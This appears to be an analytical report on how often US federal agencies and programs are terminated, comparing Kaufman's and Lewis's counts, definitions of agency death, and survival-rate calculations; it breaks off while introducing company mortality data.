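# How rarely government agencies and programs are terminated

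## What counts as the end of an agency or a program?

When a government closes an agency, cancels a program or repeals the law behind it, political scientists call this termination. They have argued over how often it happens since 1976, when Herbert Kaufman published *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* For decades most of them held that an agency, once created, almost never closes. Later counts found that more than half of the US federal agencies created after 1945 were gone by 1997, yet a count of federal programs found that about 1 percent ended outright each year. Much of the disagreement comes from how each researcher defined an end. For example, in 2025 the United States and Britain renamed and refocused their young AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Whether either institute ended depends on the definition used.

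A government can close an agency but continue its work. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower's Secretary of Agriculture, Ezra Taft Benson, closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. The bureau had annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi that touched on race. Benson transferred its functions to the Agricultural Marketing Service and the Agricultural Research Service, as the political scientist David Lewis recounts in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002).

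An agency can end while its function continues. In this report, an agency is a named government organization, such as a bureau, office or commission, with its own staff and duties. A function is the task it performs. A program is a funded activity, set up by law or executive order, that an agency runs and that can move from one agency to another. Learn and Serve America, for example, was a program run by an agency called the Corporation for National and Community Service. Congress often gives a duty to the head of a department without naming an office to perform it, so the office that performs it can be abolished without any change to the law.

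Functions often outlast agencies. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, and moved its regulatory duties to two new bodies and a restructured Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (Carpenter and Lewis 2004, *Political Learning from Rare Events*). But when Congress closed the Bureau of Mines in 1995, most of the bureau's functions ended too.

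### Who creates a US agency, and who can end it

Congress can create an agency by passing a statute that sets out its structure and powers. The executive branch cannot abolish such a statutory agency alone. Few court rulings address this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a legal guide for members of Congress. The main one dates from 1973, when President Nixon wanted to shut the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran antipoverty grants. His budget message that January requested no money for the office for the coming fiscal year, and the office's head then told grant recipients to start winding down. A federal district court stopped the office's head, holding that a duty to carry out a program gives an official no power to discontinue it, and that his plan to terminate the office was "unlawful as beyond his statutory authority".

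Between 1932 and 1984 Congress also periodically let the president submit reorganization plans to merge, move or abolish parts of the executive branch. Under most versions of this authority, a plan took effect unless one or both houses voted it down. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025), and used them to create the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1978. The limits on what a plan could abolish kept changing. The 1932 act forbade the president to abolish any agency, while the 1933 act allowed it for anything smaller than a department. From 1939 a plan could abolish an agency only once it had no functions left. The 1945 act let plans abolish functions too, but in 1977 Congress barred them from abolishing enforcement functions and statutory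 programs.

A reorganization plan could abolish an agency that Congress had created by statute. Congress established the National Aeronautics and Space Council by a 1958 act, for example, and a plan abolished it in 1973, according to the U.S. Government Manual's *History of Agency Organizational Changes* (2016). In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot block executive action without passing a law. Congress then ratified the old plans by statute, so ending an agency based on one of them now takes an act of Congress. The authority to submit new plans lapsed in 1984. *H.R. 1295* (2025) would revive it, and a committee reported the bill to the full House in 2026.

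Presidents can also create agencies by executive order. In *Agencies by Presidential Design*, Howell and Lewis (2002) examined 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995 and found that those created by executive action were significantly less insulated from presidential control than those created by Congress. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority*, a president may abolish an office that he established but may not reorganize in direct violation of an act of Congress. A successor can also revoke the order, which exposes these agencies to political turnover, meaning a change in the party or leader in power since the agency was created.

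Some offices exist only by departmental order. A general "housekeeping" statute lets department heads make rules for running their departments, and they have used it, together with their power to delegate, to set up offices that no act of Congress mentions. The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare created an Office of Human Development Services this way in 1977. A later secretary can generally abolish such an office by order, as long as no statute requires it to exist. Departments rearrange offices far more often than they abolish them. For example, the Administration on Aging, which a secretary set up in October 1965 to carry out an act of that July, moved within the bureaucracy in 1967, 1973, 1991 and 2012.

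However an agency was created, US law separates its authorization from its funding. An authorization permits a program to exist and to receive funds, while an appropriation, which Congress normally makes each year, grants the money. The Constitution bars agencies from drawing on the Treasury without a statute, and the Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending more than Congress has appropriated. For example, Congress required the Office of Economic Opportunity to run its grant programs through June 1975 but funded them only through June 1973.

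Congress can end an agency by refusing to fund it. It denied the Bureau of Mines its appropriation in 1995, and the bureau dissolved within three months, eliminating more than 1,200 jobs (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, 2010). A legislature can also schedule the decision in advance through a sunset review, under which an agency ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

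### Four rules for counting a death

Kaufman's rule makes it hard for an organization to count as dead. He counted an organization as alive, even if its name or place changed, as long as it had "uninterruptedly maintained organizational boundaries", meaning that a line could still be drawn around the same continuing group.

To classify several hundred agencies, Lewis started with the *United States Government Manual*, the government's own directory, which has an appendix of agencies abolished since 1933. He removed those that had only changed their names or moved whole into a larger body. He counted an agency as terminated if it had disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed. In the second case, he acknowledged, the staff and some of the work carry on, but the agency has lost its identity. His test for a new agency is slightly looser,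 requiring only a new name and different functions. Read literally, the two tests allow an agency to count as new even if its predecessor does not count as terminated.

Researchers disagree about whether the National Archives Establishment ended in 1949, when it lost its independence and became the National Archives and Records Service within the General Services Administration, with new responsibilities for federal records. Lewis counts the Service as a new agency. Boin and colleagues, who in doubtful cases look for a new name, a new organization chart and new leadership, count it as the same agency because it kept its director, building and staff. They note that Lewis's criteria produce significantly more creations and terminations.

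Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell track programs rather than agencies. They ignore name changes and distinguish deaths from mutations, in which a program merges, splits or moves and continues in another form. Under this rule, closing an agency does not count as a death if its programs continue elsewhere.

Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), a group at Leiden University, propose in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* that researchers record "transitions" rather than classify organizations as dead or alive. Transitions include changes of name, parent organization, rank or legal autonomy, as well as mergers, splits and abolitions. Their encyclopedia entry, *Organizational Demography* (2017), reserves the word "termination" for full abolition, merger, or a split into separate new bodies, and treats it as one kind of transition among several. Recording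 all of these changes makes a dataset useful under both strict and broad definitions, because researchers can exclude renamings they think trivial but cannot recover ones that were never recorded.

The Harbor Survey Office, an invented agency in the Commerce Department, runs two programs of equal size, one that charts harbors and one that inspects buoys. Congress renames it the Coastal Mapping Service, moves it to the Interior Department and drops the buoy inspections, which no other agency takes up. The director and most of the staff stay.

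| Rule | What the researcher follows | Result for the Harbor Survey Office |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | The boundary around a continuing group | Alive, under a new name |
| Lewis | Name, location and functions | Terminated; the Coastal Mapping Service counts as a new agency |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Each program | Harbor charting mutates; buoy inspection dies |
| Kuipers and colleagues | Every structural change | Two transitions (new name, new parent department) and no termination |

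None of these answers is wrong. Kuipers and colleagues trace the differences to what researchers want to explain. Those who study political control over the bureaucracy treat nearly every reorganization, even a change of name, as an act of power worth recording. Those who study how an organization adapts over its life treat the same events as part of one continuing history. These definitions affect the reported termination rates. Kuipers and colleagues rank twelve studies by how readily their definitions count a change as an end. The most cautious, MacCarthaigh (2014), reports that 0.4 percent of organizations were terminated a year, and the least cautious, James and colleagues (2015), reports 3.1 percent. The studies also differ in country and period, so definitions cannot account for the whole gap.

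### Agencies that survive only in law

An agency can also be terminated de facto, meaning that it keeps its legal existence but loses its staff, money or work. The Office of Economic Opportunity came close to this in 1973, and the 2025 reorganization of the Department of Health and Human Services raised the question of de facto termination again. The department's plan appeared to dissolve the Administration for Community Living "at least in name", in the words of the Congressional Research Service, and left it unclear who would take over its functions. In May 2025, nineteen states and the District of Columbia sued over the reorganization and its staff cuts.

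The main datasets don't count such cases as terminations. Lewis relies on the *Manual*'s list of abolished agencies, and Boin and colleagues date a termination to the year of formal abolition, merger or split. Both would therefore count an office with no budget and three employees as surviving. The opposite error is also possible, since Lewis's rule can count an agency as terminated when most of its staff are in their old jobs under a new agency name. A count of terminations is therefore only a rough guide to how much working capacity a government has lost.

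### Measuring the risk

Even after researchers agree on what counts as an end, they can measure how often agencies close in several ways. Suppose a government founds ten agencies on the same day and a researcher follows them for ten years. Two close at the end of their second year, one at the end of its fourth and two at the end of their sixth. The other five are still open when the study stops.

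The natural unit for counting risk is the agency-year, one agency observed for one year. Lewis counts the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995, as 23 agency-years. The ten invented agencies add up to 70 agency-years (4 + 4 + 12 + 50).

The hazard rate is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Formally, for an agency of age *t*,

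$$h(t)=\lim_{\Delta t \to 0}\frac{\Pr(\text{dead by } t+\Delta t \mid \text{alive at } t)}{\Delta t}$$

With yearly data, the hazard is the number of deaths in a year divided by the number of agencies alive when the year began. It is two in ten (20 percent) in the second year, one in eight (12.5 percent) in the fourth, two in seven (about 29 percent) in the sixth, and zero in every other year. Over the decade there are five deaths in 70 agency-years, an average of about 7 percent a year.

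Half of these agencies died, and the risk of dying in an average year was 7 percent. The two figures describe the same record but give different impressions. To compare studies of different lengths, Kuipers and colleagues divide the share that died by the number of years studied, which here gives 5 percent. This is lower because the calculation keeps counting agencies after they have closed. In a study such as Lewis's, where new agencies appear throughout the period, it also counts years before some of them existed.

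The five survivors' lifespans are unknown, except that each is at least ten years, a problem statisticians call censoring. Leaving the survivors out gives an average life of four years, and treating them as if they all closed on the last day gives seven. Both are too low. Hazard methods avoid this bias by counting each survivor as at risk for ten years without assuming when it will end, though the standard models assume that every agency will end eventually. Lewis tested how much this assumption mattered by supposing that his surviving agencies would last another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects of an agency's fixed characteristics shrank but remained statistically significant.

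Survivorship bias is a more serious problem because it affects which agencies are in the sample before any calculation starts. A second researcher who first listed the invented agencies at the start of year seven would find five. All five would still be open at the end of year ten, and she would conclude that agencies do not die. Kaufman's sample had a milder form of this fault, and he conceded that it leaned heavily toward continuity. He compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Boin and colleagues list 63 federal organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 43 of which opened and closed between those years.

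## Where does the claim that agencies are nearly immortal come from?

American politicians complained that agencies never die long before political scientists studied the question. The Democratic platform of 1932 promised to cut the cost of the federal government by at least 25 percent, partly by "abolishing useless commissions and offices". A year later James Byrnes, a Democratic senator, told the Senate that "the nearest earthly approach to immortality is a bureau of the federal government". The Cato Institute's *Who said*, a short post on the line's origin, credits it to Byrnes, though many people associate it with Ronald Reagan, who used a version in a 1964 speech. When Byrnes spoke, Franklin Roosevelt was setting up the New Deal organizations, but most of those from his first term had closed by 1973.

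### Clients, allies and resources

*Public Administration* (1950), a textbook by Herbert Simon, Donald Smithburg and Victor Thompson, offered an explanation for why agencies last so long. It treated them as organizations struggling to survive. An agency depends on outsiders for money and legal authority, so its leaders cultivate the clients who use its services and the legislators who vote on its budget. These supporters defend the agency when someone proposes to close it. The argument doesn't imply that agencies are immortal, since an agency that loses its supporters, or never finds any, should be easy to close.

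An agency's clients defend it well because they have more at stake than anyone else. Suppose a program pays $10 million a year, split evenly among 500 firms. If the program closes, each firm loses $20,000 a year, while 200 million taxpayers save five cents each. The firms will write to their representatives, but few taxpayers will. Legislators with many such firms in their districts also have a reason to seek seats on the committee that oversees the program, so an agency's overseers are often its allies.

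The economist Anthony Downs added that most agencies don't sell anything. A firm whose customers won't cover its costs eventually runs out of money. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Downs argued that a bureau can keep going even if its services cost more than they are worth to their users, because its income comes from a legislature. *Not With A Bang, But A Whimper* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) cites Downs for the stereotype of government as a monopoly that does not seek profit, and contrasts it with the stereotype of the firm in a ruthless market. Meier and Bohte say that neither stereotype is meant to describe real organizations.

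Downs himself thought new bureaus were fragile. To become secure, a bureau had to pass what he called an initial survival threshold by growing large enough to be useful and lasting long enough to build routine relations with its clients. After that, he expected it to die rarely, partly because the leaders of an old bureau would rather change its purpose than let it close.

The political scientist Theodore Lowi tied survival to age more directly. He wrote in *The End of Liberalism* (1979), in a passage that Lewis quotes, that an established agency's resources favor its survival and that "the longer agencies survive, the more likely they are to continue to survive". Lowi disliked how agencies settled into comfortable bargaining with organized interests. He proposed that every law setting up an agency expire after five to ten years, so that Congress would have to reconsider it.

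Lowi was claiming, in effect, that the hazard rate falls as an agency ages. But a falling rate would not show that age protects agencies. Imagine 100 new agencies, of which 50 are fragile, with a 20 percent chance of closing each year, and 50 are sturdy, with a 2 percent chance. Each agency's chance stays the same as it ages. About 11 of the 100 close in the first year. After ten years about 46 are left, about 41 of them sturdy, and only about 4 percent of the 46 close in the following year. The hazard rate has fallen by more than half because most of the fragile agencies have already closed. Support for Lowi's mechanism would require evidence that the same agency becomes harder to close as it gets older. Carpenter and Lewis later found that the risk peaks about five years after an agency's creation, which is closer to Downs's picture of a dangerous early period than to a steady decline from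 creation.

### The obstacles to closing anything

In the 1970s a small group of policy scholars began to ask why governments find it so hard to end policies and programs. Eugene Bardach gave several reasons in *Policy Termination as a Political Process* (1976). Legislators often design policies to last, since people won't make plans around a benefit that may vanish. Closing a program starts a bitter fight because the people it hurts know who they are and feel wronged. Officials dislike admitting past mistakes, and they may be unwilling to wreck a working organization to get rid of one bad policy. Politicians also get more credit for starting programs than for ending them.

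Bardach distinguished between termination with a "bang", when a single authoritative decision ends an agency or policy, and termination with a "long whimper", when it slowly loses its funding, which can end it in practice.

Peter deLeon, who worked on the same problem at the RAND Corporation, listed six obstacles to termination in *Public Policy Termination* (1978). Some repeat Bardach's, such as people's reluctance even to think about ending a policy and the coalitions that form between the groups that benefit from it and the staff who run it. DeLeon also stressed that governments build institutions to be permanent and that the law can obstruct termination, as when a court stopped President Nixon from shutting the Office of Economic Opportunity. Termination also requires political capital, and often money, at the start, while the savings come later.

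One obstacle to termination, which deLeon called dynamic conservatism, is that an organization can survive by changing. When its original task is finished or fails, its leaders find it another. The Bureau of Mines may be an example. Boin and colleagues describe how the government founded it in the early twentieth century to make mining safer, then created a rival agency to do the same job in 1973. The bureau lasted another 22 years. The Federal Helium Reserve, created in the 1920s to supply the nation's airships, outlived the airship fleet by decades.

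These lists give plausible reasons why termination is rare, but they don't measure how rare it is. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines in a few months, even though the bureau had a founding statute, an industry that used its research and 85 years of history. To learn whether such cases are exceptions, researchers had to count terminations.

### Kaufman's count

Kaufman, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, did this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He called the 79-page book a "pilot investigation". Before counting anything, he set out the reasons to expect government organizations to live long and the reasons to expect them to die early.

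Most of the protective forces he described were already familiar. Many agencies have a basis in statute, so closing them takes a new law. Congressional committees guard the agencies they oversee, partly to keep the president from controlling them. The budget is so large that reviewers concentrate on each year's increases and leave existing spending alone. An agency's staff have careers to protect and often believe in the work. Its clients will lobby for it, and so will professional associations whose members deal with it.

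*Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire*, published in *Washington Monthly* the same year (1976), made a popular version of the argument. It claims that a founding law protects an agency through inertia, and does so better than an executive order can. The article discusses the Federal Energy Administration, which Congress set up as a temporary agency in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. The agency's mission was energy independence, which made sense only if another embargo might come, so its officials had a reason to keep warning of one. But the agency closed in 1977, when Congress folded it into the new Department of Energy. Its work continued there, so the case supports the view that government functions persist but counts against the claim that agencies do.

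Kaufman thought agencies faced real dangers too. They compete with one another for money and jurisdiction. People who failed to stop an agency's creation may try to destroy it when they get the chance. An agency's work can also become obsolete, and Boin and colleagues mention the Steamboat Inspection Service and the Fixed Nitrogen Research Lab as bodies that plainly belonged to another era. Kaufman looked only at how many organizations had closed. As Lewis points out, he did not test whether any of these dangers made closure more likely.

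He studied organizations inside the executive departments, such as Agriculture and the Treasury, and left out independent bodies such as the regulatory commissions. He listed the organizations that existed in 1923 and in 1973, and traced each one on the 1923 list forward to see whether it still existed. Under his boundary rule, a renamed organization could still count as surviving.

| Kaufman's organizations | Number |
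|---|---|
| Existing in 1923 | 175 |
| Of these, still existing in 1973 | 148 |
| Of these, gone by 1973 | 27 |
| Created after 1923 and existing in 1973 | 246 |
| All organizations existing in 1973 | 394 |

About 85 percent of the organizations that existed in 1923 still existed fifty years later, and the total number of organizations had more than doubled. Recorded births outnumbered recorded deaths nine to one, but the births include only organizations that lasted until 1973.

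Kaufman also found that both births and deaths came in spurts, so a fifty-year average is a poor guide to the risk at any one time. A study of a single decade could find almost no deaths or a cluster of them, depending on whether the decade was quiet or one of reorganization. The clustering also suggests that something outside the agencies contributed to the deaths, since they would be less likely to bunch together if each agency died of its own failings.

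To judge whether 27 deaths was a lot, Kaufman compared the government organizations he studied with businesses over the same half century. Businesses failed at an average rate of about 57 per 10,000 a year, compared with about 28 for the government organizations. By this measure, government organizations died about half as often as businesses, a smaller advantage than their reputation would suggest.

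Kaufman's comparison of agencies with businesses is loose. The standard series on business failures at the time counted a firm as failed only if it closed owing money to its creditors, so it missed the many owners who paid their debts and closed. Kaufman's method missed short-lived agencies, so both death rates were understated. A bureau inside a department is also less like an independent firm than like a division of a large company, which can disappear in a reorganization without anyone recording a failure. Later researchers have made better comparisons, but Kaufman's was enough to show that the difference between government and business might be one of degree.

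### How a cautious book got a bold reputation

Based on Kaufman's numbers, the answer to the question in his title is a qualified no. Lewis's 2002 article, which did the most to overturn the old view, summarizes him as arguing that agencies are "not immortal but generally quite durable". Lewis's *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) goes further and cites Kaufman as evidence that agencies close at "non-trivial" rates.

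Some early readers took away the opposite message. In *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, a joint review of Kaufman's book and one by the economist Ludwig von Mises, Melvin Barger told readers of the libertarian magazine Reason that Kaufman "answers his question in the affirmative". He added that future agencies would take on the immortality of the existing ones. His reading is partly understandable, because Kaufman spent much of the book explaining why efforts to hold back the growth of government usually fail, and ended by suggesting that the "only course open seems to go on as before". A reader worried about the size of government could easily take "most agencies survive and new ones keep arriving" to mean "agencies never die", but the first statement is about the total, which can grow quickly even while many individual agencies close.

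Lewis argues that the belief in agency immortality lasted so long because almost nobody collected data and because the belief contains some truth, since the federal government rarely gives up an authority once Congress has enacted it. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining duties. A trucking or railroad executive who still had to deal with federal regulators could reasonably have thought that the agency had survived.

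Kaufman suggested that an organization's survival depends on how well it adapts to changes around it, but he did not claim to know why some organizations outlast others. According to Boin and colleagues, he was quick to point out the limits of his findings. In a later book, *Time, Chance, and Organizations* (1985), he argued that survival depends more on luck than on skill.

### Twenty-seven out of how many?

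Kaufman acknowledged, among other limits, that his sample was biased "heavily in favor of continuity." It missed every organization that opened and closed between his two lists.

A simple model shows how much such a method can miss. Suppose a government opens ten agencies at the start of every year for fifty years, and each agency has a 4 percent chance of closing in any year. The number still open at the end is

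$$10\sum_{a=1}^{50}0.96^{a}\approx 209$$

The government has opened 500 agencies and closed about 291 of them. A researcher who compares a list from the start with a list from the end will find 209 births and no deaths among these agencies. She would find no deaths whether the yearly risk of closure were 1 percent or 20 percent, and only the number of births would change. This method therefore cannot measure the death rate of agencies created after the first list.

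Kaufman's count of 27 deaths among the 175 organizations on his first list is sound under his definition, but the group was not typical. Its members had already survived until 1923, some of them for many decades. Boin and colleagues add that many of them performed core functions of the state, which change less than the tasks government took on later in the century. The 15 percent figure therefore describes how established organizations fared and can't be used to predict how long a new agency will last.

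Later writers have made the problem worse by changing the denominator. Lewis describes Kaufman's study as covering 421 agencies, of which just 27 had ended. Kaufman's two lists do total 421 organizations, 175 from 1923 and 246 later ones that still existed in 1973. But the 246 don't belong in a calculation of the share that ended, because Kaufman's list of later organizations included only those that had survived.

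| Denominator | Deaths | Share that died |
|---|---|---|
| 175 organizations alive in 1923 | 27 | 15.4 percent |
| 421 organizations on either list | 27 | 6.4 percent |

The group of agencies that Kaufman could follow lost more than one in seven over half a century, but anyone who reads "27 of 421" as a death rate will conclude that only about one in sixteen died. Lewis does not calculate the percentage, and he explains that the sample is biased toward durable agencies. But the phrase is easy to quote without that explanation, and it exaggerates Kaufman's evidence for durability by making the death rate look less than half as high as it was.

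Lewis also objects that Kaufman looked only inside the executive departments. Citing Kenneth Meier, he suggests that agencies there may survive more easily than independent ones, in which case Kaufman would have underestimated the overall death rate. The New Deal organizations give some reason to doubt this. Boin and colleagues found that the 21 inside a cabinet department lasted 20.6 years on average, compared with 32.3 years for the 42 elsewhere. These averages treat organizations that still existed in 2007 as if they had ended then, and they cover a single unusual period. Still, it isn't clear which way the restriction to departments biased Kaufman's result. It did leave out a large part of the government, since two-thirds of the New Deal organizations were outside the departments.

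The missing short-lived agencies clearly bias the result toward durability, and it is possible to work out how many there would need to be to change the picture. If the departments opened and closed *x* organizations between Kaufman's two lists, the true share that died is

$$\frac{27+x}{421+x}$$

For the share to reach one half, *x* would have to be 367, which means more than seven agencies a year were created and ended without being recorded, for fifty years. That seems high, because Lewis searched the whole federal government over a period of about the same length, used a looser definition of termination, and found only 251 endings among agencies created during it. The agencies missing from Kaufman's lists therefore probably explain only part of the difference between his result and later ones. Much of the rest may come from his strict rule for what counts as a death.

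## How often do agencies die when the short-lived ones are counted?

Lewis showed in his 2002 study that more than half of the US federal agencies that opened after the Second World War had closed by the end of 1997. He followed each agency from the year it opened, so his count includes agencies that Kaufman's two lists would have missed, such as one that opened in 1950 and closed in 1953.

He took his agencies from the *United States Government Manual*. He found those that opened after 1945 and closed before 1998 in its appendix of abolished bodies, and those still open in the index of the 1996–97 edition. He kept cabinet departments, administrations, bureaus and large offices. He left out advisory boards, quasi-official bodies such as the Smithsonian Institution, and organizations the United States shares with other countries. He also left out teaching and research institutions such as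 the Air Force Academy and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the support offices that every department has, and any office too small for the *Manual* to list.

These exclusions probably make agencies look a little more durable than they are. Advisory commissions are often set up to write one report, and Lewis expected small agencies to be easier to close than large ones.

The final list has 426 agencies, which Lewis observed for a total of 6,550 agency-years. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies had closed and 175 were still open. Agencies closed in almost every year of the period. The government still kept growing, because it opened about five agencies for every three it closed.

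### 59 percent or 62 percent?

Lewis counts 251 closed agencies out of 426, which is 59 percent, but his article gives the share as 62 percent, both in its summary and beside that count. Leaving out the three agencies that drop out of his statistical models doesn't explain the difference, since 251 of 423 is also 59 percent. The article also gives the share still open as 38 percent, when 175 of 426 is 41 percent, so the mistake is more than a single misprint. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary of the article for general readers, has the correct figure of 59 percent.

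The wrong figure also appears in later work. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, reviewed death rates in government, business and the nonprofit sector. Her table lists Lewis's result as 262 deaths among 423 agencies, or 62 percent, but Lewis reported 251 deaths.

Researchers have since revised the data several times. Carpenter and Lewis removed two courts, some bodies that turned out to be advisory, and the agencies that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary. This left 398 agencies, of which 227 had closed. The share that had closed fell mostly because of the temporary agencies, since 18 of the 20 in Lewis's models had closed. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, went through a 2003 version of the data, and their figures add up to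 238 closures among 439 agencies. Glosser and Jochim (2009), whose totals Glor reports, found 250 closures among 450 agencies.

| Version of the data | Agencies | Closed by the end of the data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, 2002 | 426 | 251 | 59 percent |
| Carpenter and Lewis, 2004 | 398 | 227 | 57 percent |
| Glosser and Jochim, 2009 | 450 | 250 | 56 percent |
| Lewis's 2003 data, from Kuipers and colleagues | 439 | 238 | 54 percent |

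Lewis's argument therefore depends little on whether 59 or 62 percent of the agencies had ended. The share is above half in every version of the data, though no version supports his statement that it was "over 60%."

### The risk in a single year

The share that closed depends heavily on how long a researcher watches. The average agency in Lewis's data was under observation for only about 15 years, since many opened in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. An agency that opened in 1995 had almost no time to close before the study stopped. The yearly death rate allows for this:

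$$\frac{251}{6550}\approx 0.038$$

In an average year, about 3.8 percent of agencies closed. The cleaned data give almost the same rate, 3.6 percent (227 deaths in 6,299 agency-years). At a constant 3.8 percent a year, half of new agencies would close within about 18 years.

An agency's risk of termination changes with its age. Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk peaked at about five years and then fell unevenly, with a second bump at 28 years. They suspect the bump is due to chance, because few agencies in the data had reached that age. The 3.8 percent figure is an average over mostly young agencies, so it probably overstates the risk to an agency that has already lasted several decades.

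### Independent agencies up to 2011

Lewis's data stop in 1997. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) tracked a narrower group of agencies to the end of 2011. They also used the *Manual*, but included only bodies it listed as independent agencies for at least one year from 1935 onward. They left out bureaus inside cabinet departments and component offices of larger agencies, which they thought close much more easily. They counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished, split or merged it, or absorbed it into another body.

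Of the 142 independent agencies, 74 (52 percent) had ended by December 31, 2011, compared with 59 percent of the agencies in Lewis's data. But the independent agencies were observed for about 34 years on average, more than twice as long as Lewis's. Their yearly death rate was therefore much lower, at 74 deaths in 4,885 agency-years, or 1.5 percent, which is well under half of Lewis's rate.

A burst of early deaths raises even this average. In their working paper on the same agencies, Kuipers and colleagues found that 46 percent of those that ended had both opened and closed under Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman, in the 1930s and 1940s. Many of these were set up to deal with the Depression or the Second World War. The other 40 or so ended over a much longer period, so an independent agency in 1990 or 2005 probably faced a risk of termination below 1.5 percent a year.

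Boin and colleagues stopped at 2011 because they did not have data for the next two years. Neither their rate nor Lewis's covers the federal reorganizations of 2025.

### Explaining the gap with Kaufman

If agencies closed at Lewis's average rate every year, the share still open after half a century would be

$$\left(1-\frac{251}{6550}\right)^{50}\approx 0.14$$

About 85 percent of the organizations Kaufman counted in 1923 still existed in 1973, which is what a constant termination risk of about 0.33 percent a year would produce. Lewis's annual rate is more than eleven times as high.

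Part of this difference arises because many of Kaufman's organizations had already survived their early years, when agencies are more likely to end, by 1923. In the count of independent agencies, 41 of the 74 that ended did so within twelve years of opening. The first twelve years of all 142 agencies add up to at most 1,704 agency-years, so the death rate during that stage was at least 2.4 percent a year. The other 33 deaths were spread over at least 3,181 later agency-years, so the rate for older agencies was at most about 1 percent a year.

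Looking only at established independent agencies lowers the death rate by about a third, from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. The share surviving fifty years would rise from about 47 percent to about 60 percent. This difference is substantial but far too small to explain Kaufman's result on its own.

Lewis's own data don't support his suggestion that Kaufman also made agencies look too durable by studying only the cabinet departments. In the 2003 version of the data, Kuipers and colleagues found that 185 of 291 agencies without independent status had ended (64 percent), compared with 53 of 148 independent ones (36 percent). If agencies inside the departments close more often, Kaufman's restriction should have raised his death rate. The comparison is imperfect because it uses shares instead of yearly rates, and because the group without independent status may include White House offices as well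 as departmental bureaus.

Kaufman's organizations may also have had stronger legal foundations. Lewis notes that agencies from before 1933 were more likely to be based on a statute, and he estimates that statutory agencies are about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. About half of the agency-years in the cleaned data belong to statutory agencies. If his estimate is right, an overall rate of 3.8 percent a year would mean about 2.5 percent for statutory agencies and 5.1 percent for the rest. At 2.5 percent a year, about 28 percent of agencies would last fifty years. So even if all of Kaufman's organizations were statutory, most of the gap would remain.

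Older agencies, many of which carried out core functions of the state, may have been more durable for other reasons. Lewis's data can't show whether they were, because the data contain no agency from before 1946. He warned against assuming it, because people remember the old agencies that still exist and forget the ones that don't. Few people now have heard of the Grain Futures Administration, the U.S. Railroad Administration or the U.S. Shipping Board.

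The remaining difference is the rule for what counts as a death. Kuipers and colleagues think Kaufman's boundary rule was somewhat conservative, and that Lewis's rule, which can count a death even when much of the staff carries on, may have raised his death rate.

The evidence is contradictory on how often agencies turn into something else instead of disappearing, so it is unclear how much counting these changes as deaths affects the death rate. Peters and Hogwood (1988) recorded every beginning, termination and succession in the federal bureaucracy from 1933 to 1982, where a succession means that one organization replaces another. According to Glor, they found 314 terminations and about 1,100 successions. Counting both as deaths would give about 4.5 times as many deaths as counting only terminations. Among the independent agencies in the 2016 study, however, only 8 of the 74 deaths were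 mergers, absorptions or replacements. Leaving those out would lower the death rate by 11 percent.

Lewis's rule falls between these extremes. It doesn't count simple renamings or whole transfers, so it excludes many of the changes that Peters and Hogwood would record. For example, he left the Social Security Administration out of his data when it became independent in 1994, because it kept its name. Measuring the rule's effect would require checking, for each of his 251 terminations, whether Kaufman would have called the organization dead.

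| Difference between the two studies | Likely effect on the yearly death rate |
|---|---|
| Kaufman's organizations had already survived their early years | Lower by about a third |
| Kaufman looked only inside the departments | No reduction, and possibly an increase |
| More of Kaufman's organizations rested on statutes | Lower by about a third |
| Kaufman used a stricter rule for death | Lower by somewhere between 11 and 78 percent |
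| Kaufman's organizations were older and did more of the state's core work | Unknown |

Applying the three measurable reductions together would lower Lewis's death rate from 3.8 percent a year to between 0.4 and 1.6 percent. Between 46 and 82 percent of agencies would then last fifty years. The upper end is close to Kaufman's 85 percent, but only if the rule for what counts as a death has the largest effect the evidence allows. The calculation also overstates the reductions' combined effect, because they overlap. For instance, older agencies are more likely to be statutory, so some of the protection that seems to come from age may come from the law.

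The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. An established bureau backed by statute had a good chance of lasting fifty years as a recognizable group, while a typical new agency of the postwar period was more likely than not to lose its identity within twenty. Lewis's rate is the better starting point for estimating how long a new agency will last.

### Agencies and companies

Kaufman estimated that businesses failed about twice as often as government organizations ended. Better data now exist for publicly traded companies. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 of them in North America between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the financial database Compustat, and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

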